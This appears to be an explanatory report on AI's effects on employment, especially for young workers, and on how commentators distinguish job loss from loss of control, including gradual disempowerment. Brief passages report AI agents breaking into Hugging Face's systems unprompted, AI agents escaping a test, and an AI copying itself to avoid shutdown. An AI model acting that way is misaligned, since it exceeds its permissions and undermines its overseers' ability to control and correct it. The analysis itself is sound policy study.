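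Suppose two firms each employ 20 people, and each person completes 10 orders a month. One firm prepares tax returns and the other builds websites. AI then doubles the number of orders each person can complete, and competition forces both firms to halve their prices.

| | Tax firm | Website firm |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a month before AI | 200 | 200 |
| Orders a month at half the price | 280 | 500 |
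| Orders each worker can complete with AI | 20 | 20 |
| Workers needed | 14 | 25 |

Few people need a second tax return, however cheap it is, so the tax firm cuts six jobs. Many small businesses wanted a website but couldn't afford one, so the website firm adds five.

The difference comes from the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. For an elasticity of ε, if productivity rises by a factor of a and the price falls by the same factor, employment changes by a factor of a^(ε−1). Employment therefore rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The tax firm's elasticity is about 0.5 and the website firm's is about 1.3.

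The formula assumes that customers receive the whole saving. If the website firm kept its old price, it would probably get no extra orders and could do the existing work with 10 people. If it did cut the price, its new customers might come from a competitor, which would then cut jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) points out that even without a price cut, a bank whose junior staff work faster can choose to hire fewer of them, or keep the same team and do more or deeper analysis.

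### More code, but less extra software

The best evidence of gains comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The study used records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, it also tracked colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

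The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 46 percent, to AI, because other things were also changing at the company. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

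Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI tools reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, although this is a crude test of quality.

The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two methods that compare new users only with colleagues who had not yet started estimate average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, but neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard. He et al. think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Even there, the estimated gain was only 12 percent in code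 collections started before 2022, and the true gain could have been zero.

Much of the extra code may never reach a customer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total downloads did not rise.

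Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25, so a shortage of human effort limits output. If the two carried equal weight, unlimited AI effort with the same amount of human effort would raise output by only about 26 percent.

Matching similar developers can't rule out that some people adopt AI just as they start a busy project. App stores also carry only some of the world's software, so flat downloads don't prove that the extra code was useless. Flat downloads do matter for jobs, though, because programming had become cheaper without bringing in new customers like those who let the website firm in the example above expand.

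A study of customer-support staff, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, found that an AI assistant helped novices much more than experienced workers, partly by passing on the best workers' practices. Such help could make employers more willing to hire inexperienced people.

### How far adoption has gone

According to Employ America, a labour market research group, 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. Census figures discussed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026 showed a rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. These figures are a poor measure of how much each firm uses AI, because a firm that drafts a few emails with it counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around it.

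Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measured how much people used Claude for different work tasks in a March 2026 paper. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory greatly speed up 94 percent of tasks, but people were using Claude substantially for only 33 percent. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had jobs in which people hardly used Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap between possible and actual use to the models' limits, legal restrictions, and the need for special software and human checking. Their figures leave out other companies' AI, so actual AI use was probably higher.

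### Employment in the whole economy

National figures show no wave of job losses. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4 percent, its lowest since January 2025. Mint's *US economy unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and that employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, slightly more than one for each unemployed person.

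Low unemployment can be misleading, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The American labour force shrank by 178,000 people in November and by about a million over the year. But the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell in November, by 547,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). That fits better with retirement and tighter immigration, which economists give as likely causes, than with AI leading people to stop looking for work.

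AI has also created jobs in manufacturing and construction. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of the boom in data centres. Both had cut jobs in 2025. In Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026), the bank economist Bill Adams says that AI is restraining hiring in some industries and creating jobs in others, and concludes that this is not an "AI Jobspocalypse".

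Employment can still fall sharply in a small group without showing up in national totals, and most of the evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 million and 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much a language model could help with their tasks, and divided them into five groups. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

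Employment of the exposed young workers fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of the less exposed grew by about 10 percent. The exposed group was therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, so a general decline of the exposed occupations can't explain it.

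Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. One possible reason for the falls is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than know-how from years of practice. Base pay changed little, but the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that are also the most exposed to AI.

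Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. They find a difference of about 18 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The difference falls to 9 points once they allow for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. This may be because something other than AI hurt the market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or because AI is best at the skills that degrees teach. The data don't show which explanation is right.

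The figures may also not apply to the whole country. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical firms, and a larger share of their staff work in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a national survey, where it could have been zero.

### Is remote work the real cause?

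Jobs that AI can do tend to be jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that studies have therefore blamed AI for damage done by remote work. Employers hire beginners partly as an investment, expecting them to become more useful as they learn. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so the investment is worth less.

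Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared occupations that were more and less exposed to AI and to remote work, before and after each became common. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, greater exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Employers that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later shifted their hiring towards experienced people.

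The timing partly supports those who doubt that AI is to blame. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that graduates were also already taking longer to find jobs exposed to language models before its release. The Daily Upside reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

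Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their payroll data. Allowing for remote work narrowed their 18-point gap only to about 15 points. They also found that young workers did worse in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results disagree because the data differ, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements.

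They accept that the exposed occupations were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT, but they attribute this to the end of a pandemic boom. By November 2022 those occupations had returned to roughly their relative position of 2018 to 2019. If the end of the boom had been the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

Remote work probably explains the early fall better than AI does, since few firms used AI in 2022. It is a weaker explanation for the bank tellers and receptionists, and for the larger gap where AI does the task itself. Lambert and Schindler also studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment. Remote work and AI may also have worked together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming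 argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI could then do.

### Graduates and unemployment

Recent American graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for all workers, according to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a 42 percent underemployment rate among graduates in the second quarter of 2026. Underemployment usually means working in a job that doesn't require a degree. Many graduates blame AI, but Employ America shows that their advantage in finding work had been shrinking since the 2010s. EPI's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment had also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

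Massenkoff and McCrory looked for a wider effect on unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to Claude with the 30 percent who had no measured exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

Massenkoff and McCrory found weak evidence that hiring of young people has slowed in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in these occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to education.

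The paper's method would detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point but could miss a smaller one. It can also miss new graduates, because people who have never had a job have no previous occupation to record. The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells AI, although its main finding about young workers agrees with the payroll data. TechInformed reports that Anthropic later corrected the chart of new jobs, which had reversed the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups.

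National studies in Denmark and the United States, summarised in the International AI Safety Report, also found no clear link between AI and overall employment. The measurements are therefore consistent with AI having reduced opportunities for beginners in certain occupations, but not with it having caused mass unemployment by late 2026.

### Forecasts of larger losses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Westfield's *WFH Is a Bigger Driver of Entry-Level Job Woes Than AI* (2026) repeats his warning about entry-level jobs.

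Amodei's deadline is May 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 doesn't prove him wrong. But job losses would have to speed up greatly for him to be right. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 11 percent in three and a half years, and some of that fall probably had other causes. Those occupations are not exactly the ones Amodei meant, but a loss of half would be several times as large.

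Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that if employers dismissed everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, and none of them found other work, American unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent, which is within Amodei's range.

Official projections are far milder. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow somewhat more slowly from 2024 to 2034 in the occupations where people already use Claude most. For every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that Claude covers, projected growth over the decade is 0.6 points lower. At that rate, an occupation with three-quarters of its tasks covered, such as computer programming, would grow about 4.5 points less than one with none.

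The economist Samuel Tombs told the Los Angeles Times that he expected American job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because companies would use AI for work that people had done. The average for 2026 was about 70,000. He also blamed higher interest rates, so his forecast does not isolate AI's effect.

Such forecasts have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory cite an earlier study that judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. They add that the official projections have usually got the direction right but have been hardly more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line. That method would also miss the sudden change in what AI can do that Amodei expects.

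## How do commentators separate the singularity from the threat to jobs?

Dario Amodei warns about both dangers but treats them as separate. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers*, he named AI's economic impact, its misuse and "losing control of the model" as different problems that Anthropic was thinking about. Many commentators make the same distinction, but they don't all use the same criteria. Some consider when the harm would come or how much evidence there is for it. Others consider what would cause it, what people would lose, whether they could get it back, or what a government could do about the harm. These criteria often lead to different answers, and several of them would group permanent mass unemployment with the singularity.

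### Now or later

Commentators most often separate the two by timing, saying that AI threatens jobs now and human control later, if at all. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time and energy on "more urgent AI risks". It accepted that companies must solve the problem of control before they build superintelligence, but compared worrying about this now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison usually credited to the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

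That advice depended on Brookings's claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Thirteen months later, in August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of the work of making Anthropic's models, by the company's own rating. The ranking had lasted about a year, and anyone who ranks dangers by how soon they are expected has to redo the ranking when the forecasts change.

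Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects the two dangers in the opposite order. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, in an interview with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI and wants nobody to build superhuman AI yet. Palisade published the interview on 15 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become Permanently Unemployable*. Lin expected "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years, or around the end of 2027. By this he meant systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, including programming, film-making and politics. That standard is somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

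Lin also thought it very likely that almost everyone would become permanently unemployable. But Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a quedar sin trabajo para siempre* (2026) reports that he said no when Palisade asked whether this would happen within 15 months. Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes his reason: "There aren't enough robots yet." Companies would have to design better robots and build them in huge numbers. Meanwhile, people would lose their jobs, move briefly into other occupations, and only then find that nobody needed them. The press reports give no date for this last stage, though Townhall paraphrases him as expecting mass unemployment "much later".

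This order makes sense if software can take over research before machines can take over physical work. In the same interview, Lin predicted that within a year an AI system would be able to keep building smarter ones on its own. He therefore expects recursive self-improvement in the near term and the end of employment only in the long term.

Amodei's dates don't fit the usual order well either. In May 2025 he expected the worst job losses within one to five years. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports that he has since put "powerful AI", with all its risks, one or two years away.

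Lin's forecast is one person's opinion, and Palisade admits that the people it interviews are not a representative sample, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*. Even if he is wrong about every date, the criterion is still doubtful, because each fear has an early part and a late part. Employers may already be hiring fewer beginners because of AI, and AI agents had already broken out of a test by July 2026, but permanent unemployment and an AI takeover are still forecasts.

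### Two attempts to replace the split

Before ChatGPT was released, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to divide the debate into two camps. They described one camp as worried about near-term issues such as privacy, biased algorithms and the safety of systems close to release. The other worried about long-term concerns, which at the time included large-scale job losses as well as superhuman AI beyond human control.

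Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that the standards and institutions people create for today's systems will affect how they manage later ones. Research on making AI reliable and understandable could also help both camps. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked the camps to work together but still used the two labels.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone wanted to replace the labels. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they argued that "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together four choices about what to study:

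- present AI systems, or much more advanced ones
- immediate effects on society, or effects far in the future
- problems that researchers understand fairly well, or speculative ones
- harms of every size, or only extreme ones

AI issues differ by degree in how advanced the technology is, how far off its effects are, and how uncertain those effects are, and these differences need not go together. For example, a study of how today's recommendation systems might change politics over 50 years would combine present technology with distant, uncertain effects.

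The four choices divide job loss into two kinds. The fall in hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 involves present systems and immediate effects. It is limited in size and fairly well documented, though economists dispute its cause. The permanent unemployment Lin describes involves advanced systems and would come later, and it is both speculative and extreme, so it belongs with loss of control on all four counts. Writers who call jobs the "real" or "present" danger should therefore say which kind of job loss they mean.

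Prunkl and Whittlestone were describing research priorities, so their scheme doesn't cover who causes a harm or whether anyone can undo it. Two harms could match on all four choices and still require quite different laws.

### Observed or argued

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and to "AI 2027", a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. He puts evidence first, sorting risks into observable and speculative levels and rating each risk on its evidence, nearness, tractability (how much people can do about it) and current impact.

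| Risk | Level | Evidence | When | Tractability | Current impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | 1 | documented | now | high | over 300 million jobs at risk |
| Bias | 1 | measured | now | medium | false or distorted output in most uses |
| Concentration of power | 1 | quantified | ongoing | low | four firms control 90% of compute |
| Misaligned superintelligence | 2 | hypothetical | 5 to 10 years or more | near zero | none observed |
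| Recursive self-improvement | 2 | unobserved | unknown | intractable at present | none observed |

El Louadi concludes that governments should act on the first level now and assign a low probability to catastrophe in the near future. His main argument is that nobody had seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. Self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had designed every major advance in the structure of AI models. He adds that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

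The criterion is reasonable, since governments should generally know that a harm exists before they spend money on it, but El Louadi applies it unevenly. The 300 million jobs "at risk" have not been lost, so the figure is a forecast of what AI might do, yet he lists it under what AI has already done. National figures showed no general loss of jobs even a year later. He also gives no argument for rating displacement as highly tractable. Tractability doesn't affect the ranking anyway, because concentration of power is on the first level despite its low tractability score.

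His evidence against an explosion has similar faults. No model can score above 100 percent on MMLU, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, whatever is happening to AI research. One of his charts shows smooth progress, but he calculated the line from the growth of compute instead of plotting models' measured performance, and his formula already assumes a smooth relationship between compute and performance. The line would look much the same if AI had begun to speed up research. He also quotes what he calls an exhaustive review by "McKenzie et al.", which doesn't appear in his list of references.

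Events in 2026 tested El Louadi's scheme. He put everyday alignment failures, which he considered observable and highly tractable, in the first level and reserved the second for lethal misalignment. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face. Assigning the break-in to the first level because it was observable and nobody died would leave the second level empty until a catastrophe happened, so no smaller failure could count as a warning of one. El Louadi also accepted that data up to 2025 could not rule out later acceleration. A year later, METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research. That speedup falls short of the loop Good described, but "none observed" no longer describes the evidence well.

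The ranking has no column for severity or permanence. It also has no category for permanent mass unemployment, which is neither an observed harm nor a case of misalignment.

### Will AI transform society at all?

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, divide people by whether they think AGI would transform human society. They deliberately set aside whether the change would be good or bad. They call those who expect a transformation soon "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics".

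Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. Fisher and Severini count Vinge, Kurzweil and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among them. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it is likely but not certain. Weak skeptics accept that people can forecast technology over very long periods but think the transformationalists have chosen the wrong curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, thinks growth of this kind follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

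According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it if it did?
- Over what length of time do predictions about technology make sense?
- Will innovations appear faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back?

On the last question, they describe three possible outcomes. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and the result is a singularity.

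Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle these three questions, because the answers depend on beliefs about history. Their example is Modis, who fitted an S-curve to early figures and predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at around 72 percent. It has since reached about 92 percent. Modis assumed a ceiling by using an S-curve, just as Kurzweil assumes there is none by using an exponential. Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three questions. They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because people who believe this will race to build it first.

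Dividing commentators into transformationalists and sceptics helps explain why experts talk past one another, but it separates the two fears poorly. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Lin are all transformationalists, but Kurzweil expects immortality, Yudkowsky extinction and Lin an end to paid work. El Louadi is a sceptic who thinks job displacement demands immediate action. A person's camp is therefore a poor guide to which danger worries them. The division also leaves out who gains and who loses, as well as job losses that need no transformation, such as when an employer stops hiring junior programmers, which can happen without AGI.

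Fisher and Severini are probably also too pessimistic about evidence. Researchers can't observe the long-run future, but they have begun to measure how quickly the returns to software research diminish and how much AI speeds up that research. Whether a machine is truly intelligent also matters less here than they suggest, because an AI system that does somebody's job or breaks into a company's servers has the same effect either way.

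### Employers' decisions or the AI's own aims

The two threats can be separated by cause instead of date. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote, in a passage that Brookings quotes, that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". A company that buys software and cuts staff is responsible for the job losses because it could have decided otherwise, whereas nobody would have chosen what an uncontrolled machine does.

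Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, sees the danger in AI systems acting on their own. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he said that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems "basically of their own accord", without anyone instructing them to.

Distinguishing the two threats by cause works well in clear cases, such as a round of redundancies or an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown. It works less well when people and machines both contribute. The Hugging Face breach, for example, resulted from OpenAI's mistakes as well as its agents' behaviour. Employers are also not entirely free to decide whether to automate. A firm that keeps its staff when its rivals have automated may lose customers, so every firm might automate even though most would have preferred that none did.

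The criterion fails for one version of Lin's own forecast. He put the chance of an AI takeover below 50 percent and imagined that it could be dull. People would hand over more and more work to AI, understand less and less of what it does, and end up as contented as the idle passengers in the film *WALL-E*, but with no control. They would have lost it through their own choices, without any machine having to rebel.

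### What people lose, and whether they can get it back

The main difference between Lin's two forecasts is that people lose their pay and live on state support in one, but lose the power to decide their own future in the other. Amodei also treats job losses as a question of income. He told CNN that much of the wealth from AI would by default go to AI companies and less to ordinary people, and suggested that lawmakers consider taxing the companies (Duffy, 2025, *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment*).

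The criterion separates cases that are hard to tell apart using the others. A country in which nobody works has not lost control if voters still set the level of benefits and can change AI policy. But a country has lost control if its officials can't overrule their AI systems, even if it has full employment. The loss of jobs and the loss of control may be connected, since people with no income of their own usually have less influence over those who do.

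A stricter test is whether the harm can be reversed. Past job losses were followed by recovery. Townhall observes that earlier technologies caused painful transitions but never permanently replaced all human labour, and asks why AI should be any different. Humanity could not recover from extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares stress that there might be no second try.

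But an economy may recover too late to help some workers. If employment takes ten years to return to normal, someone who was 58 when it fell will be 68. Lin would also reject the comparison with the past, since he expects workers to have "no hope of ever finding employment again". Permanent unemployment would be bad, but people who still controlled their governments could respond by sharing the income differently or reserving some work for humans, and they could correct mistakes in that response.

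Whether a harm is reversible also affects whether the criterion of evidence is safe to use. People can wait for a harm to appear before acting if they can repair it afterwards. Waiting for proof of an irreversible harm may mean acting too late, but that is no reason to believe every prediction of disaster.

| Criterion | Threat to jobs | Singularity as catastrophe | Where the line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
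| Time | now | later, if ever | superhuman AI might come before mass unemployment |
| Evidence | observed | argued | mass unemployment is also a forecast, and some misalignment is observed |
| Cause | employers' decisions | the AI's own aims | people might hand over control willingly |
| What is lost | income | the power to decide | losing income may weaken political power |
| Reversibility | people can recover | people may not recover | some workers never recover, and some disasters from AI are repairable |
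| Remedy | support and rights for workers | audits and limits on development | some measures serve both ends |

### Different remedies

How commentators separate the two risks affects which policies they propose. Those who worry about losing control of AI want audits, tests before release, incident reports and limits on development, while those who worry about job losses want retraining, taxes, income support and employment law. Anthropic has proposals for both. According to IBTimes UK's *Human Employment Will Go Away*, its economic policy framework covers workforce training, unemployment support and possibly a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For loss of control, Amodei would start with laws that make AI companies disclose more, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and add binding rules once there was more evidence. Transformer calls this "dangerously naive" given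 Amodei's own timeline, because governments may need more than a year or two to take even the first step.

An Illinois law shows the division. It requires audits of frontier AI developers, which can reveal whether a company tests its models properly and follows its own safety rules. But an audit can't help a clerk who loses a job to a model that is safe and follows instructions.

California has barred employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The rule protects workers from being fired because of an unexplained score, but it has no effect on the goals of a frontier model. It also does less to prevent displacement than it may seem to, because a human manager can still decide to replace 100 people with software.

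A federal law could also override a state's rules on catastrophic AI risk but leave its rules on firing workers in place. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. He says it would stop states from requiring independent evaluations, published safety plans or incident reports, and would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The federal government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. The provisions he criticises concern catastrophic risk rather than employment.

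Some measures would help with both the singularity and job losses. Lin wants AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace, mainly to allow time for safety work. If progress depended only on research speed, the 1.3 years he expects before superhuman AI would become a little over five, which would also give workers and governments longer to prepare. But slowing research would not stop employers from making fuller use of existing models.

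Better measurement would also help with both problems. If auditors recorded how much of a company's research AI did without supervision, they would learn how close the company was to an intelligence explosion and how far it had automated one highly paid occupation. Governments could collect the same figures for accountants or call centres. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for labour-market shocks as well as for loss of control, and both would need figures like these.

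A tax on compute could fund income support and make very large training runs more expensive. These aims might conflict, because a tax high enough to slow development would leave less activity to tax.

California's rule may also have a wider use. Keeping a person in charge of dismissals leaves a small part of decision-making to humans, and governments could apply the same principle to releasing new models or using weapons. The principle's value depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree. A manager who approves 200 dismissals in an afternoon on a program's advice complies with the rule but decides little. The same would be true of an engineer who approves 200 changes that an AI system has made to its successor.

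## Could losing jobs to AI itself lead to loss of control?

Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, officials and executives would have less reason to care what most people wanted. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Some researchers therefore think that job losses and loss of control could be stages of one process.

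Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to people losing influence in small steps as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. They think this could end in an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever attempted a sudden takeover.

### The economy, the state and culture

People influence the economy as workers, who can refuse to do something, and as customers, whose spending determines what is profitable to make. Earlier machines replaced some kinds of labour, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people for nearly all kinds of work, including new ones. Competition between companies would push them to replace their staff, and to hand over decisions about investment and strategy once AI could make those decisions better than people. As wages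 shrank, people would also control less of the spending.

Losing control this way could feel like prosperity at first, because people can get richer even as their share of wealth and influence falls. This is called relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need.

The state depends on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. Officials can resign, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced these people, the state might run more efficiently, but citizens would have fewer ways to change its goals.

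Culture also depends on people to create and pass on stories, beliefs and customs. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it has trouble spreading. AI systems can produce and repeat ideas in enormous quantities, so an idea could spread by exploiting human weaknesses, even if it did people no good.

Changes in one area worsen those in the others. AI companies with more money can spend more on lobbying and media. Friendlier laws and attitudes speed up AI adoption, which brings the companies more money. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes the obvious remedies fragile. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend entirely on the state just as it stops needing them.

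This argument describes what might happen if AI became better or cheaper than people at almost everything. The employment figures for 2026 are far from showing that it has.

### A government that no longer needs wages

Suppose a country has 10 million workers, and its government raises $100 billion a year, mostly by taxing wages. AI then takes over most of the work. Wages collapse, but five AI companies grow so much that total tax revenue rises.

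| Yearly revenue, in billions of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 80 | 20 |
| Taxes on the five AI companies | 5 | 115 |
| Other taxes | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

The government could use the increase to pay each of the 10 million people $5,000 a year. But it now has less financial incentive to train workers. At a tax rate of 30 percent, a training scheme that cost $1 billion and raised wages by $4 billion a year would previously have paid for itself within a year. Now the same scheme might raise wages by only $0.5 billion a year, and the government would take almost seven years to recover the cost.

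A month-long general strike would once have cost the government about 7 percent of its yearly revenue in lost wage taxes, but it would now cost about 1 percent. If one average AI company moved abroad, the government would lose 15 percent. Each of the five companies pays more tax than all the workers together, so a minister who wants to protect the budget will listen to their chief executives before listening to the 10 million citizens.

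Votes could still prevent much of the harm. The citizens have 10 million votes and the companies have none, so a party that cut the payments would probably lose the next election. This protection works as long as voters can find out what the government is doing and officials carry out the policies people voted for. The companies could threaten to leave if a party promised to tax them more, but governments could weaken that threat by agreeing on a common tax rate.

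Courts could stop the government from cancelling an election or withholding payments that the law guarantees, but judges rely on officials and police to enforce their rulings. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators need a coalition of supporters, who can abandon them. A bureaucracy and police force made up of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. Rules about who may command such systems could therefore protect the courts more than any employment law.

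Ownership rules could give people an income that doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office. For example, the government might require the five companies to put 40 percent of their shares in a public fund. Every citizen would hold an equal stake in the fund and couldn't sell it. A legislature would probably find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a benefit.

The details would matter a great deal. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaska's constitution protected the fund but did not guarantee the dividend.

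### Losing control without a machine gaining it

It isn't obvious who would control this country. Power might have passed to the companies' owners or to the head of government, or perhaps nobody could steer events any longer.

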